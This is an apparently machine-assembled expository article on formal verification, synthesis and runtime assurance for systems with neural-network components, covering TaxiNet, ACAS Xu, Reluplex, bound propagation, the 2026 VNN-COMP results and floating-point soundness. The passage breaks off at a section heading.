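# Formal verification, synthesis and runtime assurance of AI-enabled systems

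## Three ways to use formal methods on a system with a learned part

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and then trying to prove that the description meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use them routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. Since about 2016, researchers have also applied them to machines with a *learned component*, a part, usually a neural network, that engineers fitted to data instead of programming by hand. One example is a car whose brakes depend on a neural network to detect obstacles in camera images, even though no line of code defines what an obstacle is.

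Engineers can check a finished design against its requirement (verification), have an algorithm construct a design that meets the requirement (synthesis), or monitor the system as it runs and step in before it breaks the requirement (runtime assurance). In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry applied all three to systems that learn, but doubted that any one would be enough for a system like a self-driving car.

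### The question and its inputs

Before a tool can prove anything, someone must write a model of the *system*, S, a model of its *environment*, E, and a *specification*, Φ, which states precisely what must hold. The tool then checks whether S satisfies Φ in E.

S and E act on one another step by step. From a given starting state they produce a *run*, a sequence of states such as the successive positions and speeds of a car. Many runs are possible because the environment can behave in many ways. The answer is yes only if Φ holds on every run. When the system contains a learned component, its outputs move the machine, and the movement changes what the component receives next. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Because of it, a network's accuracy on individual test pictures is weak evidence of whether Φ holds, since a one-metre error may disappear over the next few frames or may grow.

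### A braking car and a taxiing aircraft

Two examples recur in this literature. The first is a car with an automatic emergency brake, from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A camera films the road, a neural network checks the images for obstacles, and a controller sets the brakes according to the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The paper's sample requirement is that the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

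Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use a version small enough to write out. The state consists of the distance d and the speed v. Twenty times a second the controller picks a braking command u between 0 and 1, and the car then moves according to

rate of change of d = −v  
rate of change of v = −(2.53 + 5.40u) metres per second squared.

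One network estimates d from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another computes u from that estimate and the true speed. The car must stop before reaching a stationary obstacle when it starts up to 60 metres away and travels at up to 30 metres per second.

We can identify some unsafe starting states without running a verifier. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so from 30 metres per second it needs 30² / (2 × 7.93), or about 57 metres, to stop. A car that starts at that speed 40 metres from the obstacle will hit it whatever the networks do, and a correct verifier must report failure. The starting states worth analysing are those where avoiding a collision depends on the accuracy of the distance estimate.

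The aircraft example is TaxiNet, which Boeing developed as an experiment for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. The network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is how far the plane sits to the left or right of the centre line, and the heading error, the angle between the plane's direction and the line. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle, the plane rolls on, and the camera takes the next picture.

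Several different networks are called TaxiNet, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. On 11,108 test images, its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. For *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), researchers trained a much smaller network on a simulated Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second. They shrank each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, partly so that a verification program could finish sooner.

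The requirement varies as well. Boeing's main requirement, as Fremont and colleagues give it, is that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues check that it stays within 8 metres and never points more than 35 degrees away from the line, while Akinwande and colleagues set the limit at 10 metres. A plane that drifts 3 metres to the side and comes back fails the first requirement but meets the other two.

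### Verification, synthesis and runtime assurance

Verification happens before deployment, on a finished design. The verifier takes S, E and Φ and checks whether Φ holds. If it doesn't, the verifier usually returns a *counterexample*, a concrete run that breaks Φ. If it does, the verifier sometimes returns a *certificate*, an object that a simpler program can use to confirm the result. Neural networks are handled by specialised solvers, which bound a network's output over a whole set of inputs at once. Often the verifier reaches neither answer, and faster computers would not fully solve this. Even for linear hybrid systems, a simple class of models that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a given state.

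Anyone who relies on a yes from the verifier has to trust that Φ captures what people want, that the verifier has no bug (a certificate helps here), and that S and E resemble the machine and its surroundings. The last assumption tends to be the weakest. Akinwande and colleagues had no formula for a camera, so they trained another network to generate the image for a given distance, speed and lighting. Their guarantees hold for the system with this network in place of the camera. They measured how closely the network's images match simulated camera frames, but they state that no formal guarantee connects the network to the camera.

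Seshia and colleagues use "verification" broadly to include *falsification*, which means searching, usually by simulation, for a run that violates Φ. Falsification requires much less of S and E, since a simulator is enough even if nobody can analyse it, but it can only find counterexamples.

Synthesis, used at the design stage, takes E, Φ and a space of candidate designs and produces an S, ideally with a proof. In a common method, a learner proposes designs and a verifier returns counterexamples until none remain. Synthesis requires trusting much the same things as verification, but a gap in Φ probably does more harm here, because the algorithm may settle on any design that satisfies Φ as written. Seshia and colleagues thought synthesis was promising for single components, but expected it to be difficult or even impossible for a whole self-driving car because traffic is so hard to model.

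The third way is to check the system while it runs. A *runtime monitor* periodically checks live measurements against a given condition and raises an alarm when the condition fails or is about to fail. Adding a means of correction, such as a switch to a simple verified controller, turns monitoring into runtime assurance. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that engineers then don't need to analyse the system exhaustively in advance, but that somebody still has to write the specification.

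The list of things to trust changes but gets no shorter. It now includes the sensors, the correction mechanism, and the model that predicts the effect of the next action. For example, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a program that blocks dangerous steering commands in a TaxiNet-style task. The method requires an exact model of how the plane moves and a range for each of the network's error rates, estimated from labelled images. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and depends on the true error rates lying inside those ranges.

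The three ways produce different kinds of evidence. A certificate covers every run of a model, including runs nobody has thought of, but no run outside the model. A counterexample is a single run, which is enough to refute the claim that all runs satisfy Φ, whereas a million successful simulations don't prove it. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, divide the braking car's starting states into 10,000 cells and mark each as verified, falsified or unresolved. One confirmed failure is enough to mark a cell as falsified, even if most of the cell is safe, while a proof has to cover every point in it. A counterexample can also be *spurious*, existing only because a simplified model allows behaviour that the original does not.

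A monitor checks only the current run, up to the present moment. Because it observes the real system, it partly avoids the problem of models, but it still depends on sensors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that TaxiNet uses a network because the plane may have no other way to find its position. If a monitor compares the network's own estimate with the 1.5-metre limit, it inherits the network's mistakes.

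The methods can also support each other. Seshia and colleagues proposed proving Φ under explicit assumptions about the environment, chosen so that the system can check them as it runs. Ten years later, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar combination for systems that contain large language and vision models. In their scheme, testing and verification supply the monitors, thresholds and constraints that a runtime layer enforces. They also warn that a model's strong benchmark scores do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

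All three approaches are older than deep learning. Model checking, in which a program explores the reachable states of a finite model, goes back to work by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in 1981 and by Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in 1982. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to synthesise a program that reacts to its surroundings from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Runtime assurance comes from fault-tolerant control and is usually traced to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 and which backs up a complicated, error-prone module with a simple, verified one.

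### Safety and liveness

Specifications come in two basic kinds, which differ in what evidence can count against them. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished *safety* properties, which require that something must not happen, from *liveness* properties, which require that something must happen. "The car is always more than 5 metres from the obstacle" is a safety property, and "The aircraft eventually reaches the centre line" is a liveness property.

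Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of acceptable runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring it back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, however bad, has some continuation that lands in P.

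They then proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all runs except those in C but not in P. The intersection of C and L is exactly P, and L is a liveness property. For instance, "the plane reaches the centre line without leaving the taxiway first" splits into "it does not leave the taxiway before it reaches the line" and "it reaches the line".

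A violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so a simulation or a monitor can catch it. A liveness property cannot be shown false by any finite recording, because the required event might still happen later. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

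In practice, a deadline turns most "eventually" requirements into safety properties. When Fremont and colleagues let the plane start up to 8 metres off the line, they relaxed Boeing's requirement. The relaxed version requires the plane to come within 1.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second simulation ends. Their name for this formula contains the word "eventually", but it is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition because any violation can be detected by the end of the 30 seconds.

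### What a learned component changes

Anyone can write down what "sorted" means for a routine that sorts a list. But a specification for a network that tells pedestrians from lamp posts would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and nobody has such a definition. Dreossi and colleagues remarked that researchers did not agree on what correctness means for a learned component. Engineers instead have labelled pictures, which give the right answer for a finite set of inputs and leave the rest unspecified.

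Seshia and colleagues suggested writing the specification for the whole machine rather than the network, for example "keep a minimum distance from every object", without referring to pixels. One can then work backwards to what the network has to deliver, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet in their study of assumptions. They divided the offset and the heading into three bands each, modelled the controller and the plane's motion as a finite set of states, and allowed the network's estimates to take any value. With perfect estimates, the model never failed. An algorithm then computed the weakest condition on the estimates that still kept the plane within the 8-metre and 35-degree limits.

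The resulting rules allow the network some errors. For example, if the plane is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees further to the right, the network may misjudge either the offset or the heading by one band, but not both. Either mistake is harmless because the controller still turns left. These rules are about as close as the field has come to a written specification for perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that proving the real network and camera obey them is infeasible, so they propose using the rules for testing, training and monitoring.

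The size of the input is another obstacle. A TaxiNet image consists of 216,000 numbers. For a colour camera of 1000 × 600 pixels, Dreossi and colleagues put the number of possible images at 256 to the power 1,800,000. Nearly all of those images are static that no camera will ever record. Far less varies on a real runway, and Fremont and colleagues described that variation with six parameters: the plane's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. No formula leads from these parameters to the pixels, so researchers need a simulator or a generative network to produce the images. Otherwise they shrink the image, as with the 8 × 16 version, which means they are proving things about a different network.

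The environment is also hard to model. In older applications, such as device drivers, the boundary between the program and its surroundings is clear, and an engineer can assume that the surroundings may do anything within stated limits. Under the same assumption, another car in rush-hour traffic can always swerve into the road, so the verifier reports too many spurious counterexamples to be useful. Researchers therefore use data in place of the model. In their closed-loop study, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network confuses one band with another. Of the 7,035 test images in which the plane pointed roughly straight ahead, the network put 4,748 in the correct band, so the analysis used 0.675 as the probability of a correct classification.

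Such a table is valid if the images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, an assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues state. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways this assumption can fail. A new controller may steer the plane into positions that were rare in the data. The table still holds in that case if it lists a separate error rate for each position. New conditions may also change the error rates themselves, in which case the only protection is the margin built into the estimated ranges.

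Retraining raises a similar problem because it changes the network itself, as when Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new images. Neither a proof about the old weights nor a table of the old network's errors carries over to the new network. Seshia and colleagues concluded that verification must either account in advance for future changes in the learner or proceed incrementally as the system changes. Retraining affects runtime monitors less if they check only the motion of the plane or car. A monitor that relies on one network's measured error rates, like Scarbro and Mangal's, needs new measurements after each retraining.

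## Proofs and counterexamples for a single neural network

The network alone, without the car or the road, is the smallest part of a machine like the braking car that engineers can verify. They give a solver the network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The solver then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that produces a forbidden output. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the network never produces a forbidden output in that region.

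Most of the theory deals with one kind of network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two ReLUs are enough for a worked example:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This network computes the absolute value of x. If the input region is all x from −1 to 1 and the claim is that f is at most 1.2 there, the forbidden outputs are the numbers above 1.2. This claim is true because f never exceeds 1 on the region, but the claim that f is at most 0.9 is false. Both answers are obvious to a person who knows that f is the absolute value, but a solver must work them out from the weights alone.

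For image classifiers, the hard part is finding a property to check, because nobody can define a dog or a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests properties that can be written down, such as robustness and fairness. Researchers most often check *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a picture x, for a small number δ, if it gives the same label to every picture whose pixel values all lie within δ of those in x. The input region is then a box around x, and an output is forbidden if a different label has the top score.

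### Why ReLUs make the question hard

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so all the difficulty comes from not knowing which side each ReLU's input z is on. If the full on/off pattern is known, each ReLU that is on gives the constraints that z ≥ 0 and the output equals z, and each one that is off gives the constraints that z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. The problem is then a linear program, which means finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and computers can solve it efficiently. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

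*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that deciding whether a network can reach a forbidden output is *NP-complete*. This means that whenever a forbidden output is reachable, there is evidence of it that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for deciding reachability would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) agreed with the conclusion but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

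Katz and colleagues used an input that violates the property as the evidence, but did not show that its real-valued entries can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which can be checked with a linear program. The question is therefore easy for networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs.

The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause with alternatives q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up these values, so with n clauses it can output n exactly when the puzzle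 has a solution.

This only works if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, and a region can't exclude the fractions in between. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network that was supposed to do so, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let every number from 0 to 1 through. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. This is the example network f, shifted by a half in each direction. An absolute value is harmless on its own, but a network that contains one for every input can encode any puzzle of this type.

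Deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard with just one layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for deep networks only four units wide. Proving that no forbidden output is reachable is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even with two layers. A counterexample is a short list of numbers that anyone can run through the network, while a proof may have to cover an enormous number of on/off patterns.

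### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to keep an unmanned aircraft clear of other aircraft. The original design looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

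Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. Previous certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad output between the simulated points.

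Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also tightens the range of each variable as it runs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

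With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two.

The team then checked ten properties that an aircraft engineer would want. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four.

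Only some counterexamples revealed faults in the networks. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that has been told to turn may hear it again even when the intruder is distant. Another counterexample revealed a fault because the network departed from the original table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

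The size of the region, set by δ, affects both the proof time and the result. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five points of one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 and found a counterexample for δ = 0.05, so the limit lies between those values.

### Bound propagation

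Most leading verifiers now begin by computing bounds on the network's output, which takes less computation than an exact search. If these bounds exclude all the forbidden outputs, no exact search is needed.

The simplest version carries an interval through the network, one operation at a time. In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1. Their sum lies between 0 and 2, which neither proves nor refutes the claim that f is at most 1.2.

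The limit is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent. The sum can only reach 2 if x is 1 in the first ReLU and −1 in the second. *Linear* bounds avoid this by keeping track of x. When z ranges from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which proves the claim. In general, if z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower bound ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1, so a program can adjust α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

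*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a widely used tool, α,β-CROWN, applies this idea. A user writes the claim as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. The tool replaces every nonlinear step with straight lines and obtains a bound F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The minimum of this bound over the box is easy to find because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. In the example, F(x) = 1.2 − f(x), and the bound is 0.2 everywhere. F can include more than a network, so the same routine can check the Lyapunov and barrier conditions that control engineers use.

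Linear bounds are not exact either. At z = 0, the upper line is at ½ while the ReLU is 0. In a deep network, the slack from each layer widens the ranges in the next layer and makes its lines even looser.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the problem. It keeps a list of regions, which at first contains only the original one, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a region from the list and compute bounds on the output.
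2. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, drop the region.
3. Otherwise run the network on some promising inputs from the region. If one of them gives a forbidden output, stop and return it as a counterexample.
4. If none does, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list means that the property holds. If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

With plain intervals, proving that f is at most 1.2 takes one split, at x = 0. On the right half, x is never negative, so ReLU(−x) is 0, ReLU(x) is at most 1, and the upper limit on f is 1. The left half gives the same limit by symmetry, which proves the claim. A limit of 1 neither proves nor refutes the claim that f is at most 0.9, but running the network at x = 1 gives 1, which is a counterexample. Splitting without running the network would never settle this second claim, because the slice next to x = 1 has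 an upper limit of 1 however thin it gets.

The split at 0 cuts the input range and also fixes both ReLUs as on or off. In larger networks, cutting the input range and fixing ReLUs are separate choices. Cutting the input range works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. But a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers split on individual ReLUs instead. Once a branch has fixed all its ReLUs, the network is linear there and a linear program gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but it can take a long time. Li and colleagues stress the role of graphics processors, which can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

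### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

The misleading limit of 2 is a small instance of an older problem in model checking. Programs have too many states to explore one by one, so a verifier groups them and analyses a coarser model. This model allows everything the program can do, and usually more, so a proof about the model also holds for the program, but a counterexample may not. In 2000, Edmund Clarke and four colleagues published a systematic way to handle this, called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. The verifier checks the coarse model and tries to replay any counterexample it finds on the real program. If the replay works, the program has a bug. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier refines the model to rule it out and tries again.

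In the example, the interval calculation is the coarse model, since it ignores the fact that both ReLUs receive the same x. It gives a counterexample in which both ReLUs output 1, which suggests trying x = 1 or x = −1. The real network outputs 1 at either point, which is allowed, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the input interval at 0 refines the model, because at most one ReLU can be positive on each half.

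Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied the method to neural networks in 2010. As Katz and colleagues recount, they replaced each unit's smooth activation function with straight-line segments, passed the result to a logic solver, and improved the approximation whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample. They could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units.

Today's tools still use the loop, though often in a looser form. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searches for a counterexample by simulation. If it finds none, it calculates a rough approximation of the set of possible outputs, then a more accurate one, and finally, where it can, the exact set. Branch and bound also refines a coarse model, but it usually chooses the next split by estimating how much it will tighten the bounds, and doesn't need a spurious counterexample to guide it.

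### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

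Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rerun each counterexample on the network before they accept it. They rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which stops a benchmark with many instances from dominating the total. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, so a perfect score was 2,400.

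| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner settled 94% of the instances. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

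SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to find a proof using linear bounds, and never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. The safeNLP benchmark, in which small networks classify sentences, inflates the first figure because it supplied almost a third of all instances and more than half of the winner's counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples to the winner's 520, and 383 proofs to the winner's 1,564. The more elaborate methods evidently help mostly with proofs.

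ACAS Xu is now mainly an easy first test for verification tools. Three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, often in a few seconds. The instances cover the one property on which Reluplex had reached no verdict at all. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speed-up, but most of the tools also use bounds and splits that Reluplex lacked.

The competition also shows how far the worst case is from typical cases. One benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT instances with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as in the NP-hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100. Harder instances surely exist, but engineers can infer little about the problems they face from a proof that some instances are intractable.

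Networks in the regular track range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Some of these properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which makes them easier to prove, although others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. On two transformer image classifiers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances. ACT, which came tenth overall, returned proofs for all 200, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures with known counterexamples. On three traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved any of them.

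The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many units can be either on or off within the region. The ReluSplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, shows this by rewriting a network as another that computes exactly the same function but has more ReLUs whose state is uncertain. The rewritten network is harder to verify. The two leading tools settled all 120 instances in the benchmark, while Bright, a simpler branch-and-bound tool, settled 82.

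These numbers do not cleanly measure progress over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with the same winner and scoring, but only 16 regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list benchmarks designed for year-on-year comparison among their ideas for the future.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

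Changing the network can also yield more proofs. Ordinary training reduces the errors on the training pictures. *Certified training* also computes bounds over a box around each picture and reduces the worst error that those bounds allow. The resulting networks are more robust and have tighter bounds, so verifying them takes less work.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. *Standard accuracy* is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. A δ of 2/255 means that each colour value may shift by up to 2 steps on a scale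 from 0 to 255.

| Pictures and δ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

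The guarantees reduce accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Making a classifier robust to a change of 8 steps, which a person would barely notice, lowers that to about 57%, and the verifier can certify only about 35%.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and these alone took almost 35 days of running time. The timeouts also make it difficult to compare the networks, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, 60.28% against 66.04%. But the verifier returned no result for another 14.33% of pictures on the wide network, compared with 6.58% on the normal one. If all of those pictures were robust, the wide network would be more robust than the normal one, at 74.61% against 72.62%.

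Kaulen turned 60 of the queries into a competition benchmark, including some easy ones and 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33, while no other tool settled more than 20. He thinks verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this line of research, because better training has limited value if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

### What a verdict leaves out

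A verification result applies only to the specified input region. Certifying 66% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures means proving robustness within 6,604 small boxes, one around each certified picture, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Katz and colleagues also defined *global* robustness, which compares any two nearby inputs rather than comparing inputs to a fixed picture. Checking it is harder because the solver needs two copies of the network and can't confine its search to a small region. They succeeded only on small networks.

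Even inside the region, the permitted changes may differ greatly from those a real camera encounters. A box around a picture allows every pixel to change independently, but it rarely contains the same scene in fog or from a metre to the left. The MetaRoom benchmark in the competition instead derives the region from movements of the camera in a scanned room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees.

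The verdict also doesn't cover the machine and its surroundings. One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, is based on the taxiing problem. Its designers joined a network that generates runway images to the network that steers the plane, so the combined network takes as inputs the plane's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene. The property is that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. The result covers only how the network steers for one generated image at a time, while whether the plane stays on the taxiway depends on what happens over the following seconds.

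The braking car illustrates this gap. Suppose a verifier proves that the controller network orders full braking whenever the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. Even if the proof is correct, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that starts braking at 50 metres will crash, because it needs about 57 metres to stop. That distance depends on the brakes and is not represented in the network. Katz and colleagues, who had proved which advice the ACAS Xu networks give, recognised the same limitation. They proposed combining their method with an analysis of aircraft motion to find out whether following that advice prevents collisions.

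## How far the verifiers' own answers can be trusted

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. There is no such test when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, so users have to trust a large program unless it also returns a proof that a simpler program can check.

This asymmetry has a mathematical reason. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if the absence of a counterexample always had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most researchers doubt that they are equal, so some of these proofs must probably be very long.

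### Rounding errors

Verification theory usually treats weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. It therefore computes (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 as 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) as 1.

Rounding inside the verifier can make a bound slightly too tight, so the tool rules out a forbidden output that the network can produce. Even a verifier that never rounds would not solve the problem, because the deployed network also rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers are sound only for an idealised, full-precision network, and that this is the wrong network to verify.

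The deployed network's rounding is difficult to model. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record the order of operations. Parallel hardware can change that order from one run to the next, and the software that runs the network may merge layers or switch between algorithms for the same layer. As a result, the same file can compute slightly different functions on two machines. Integer weights avoid the ordering problem but require different solvers.

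These differences are usually tiny and matter only when an output lies close to its limit, but an attacker can look for such cases. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a systematic search can find inputs that contradict a verifier's robustness claims.

### The competition's rule for counterexamples

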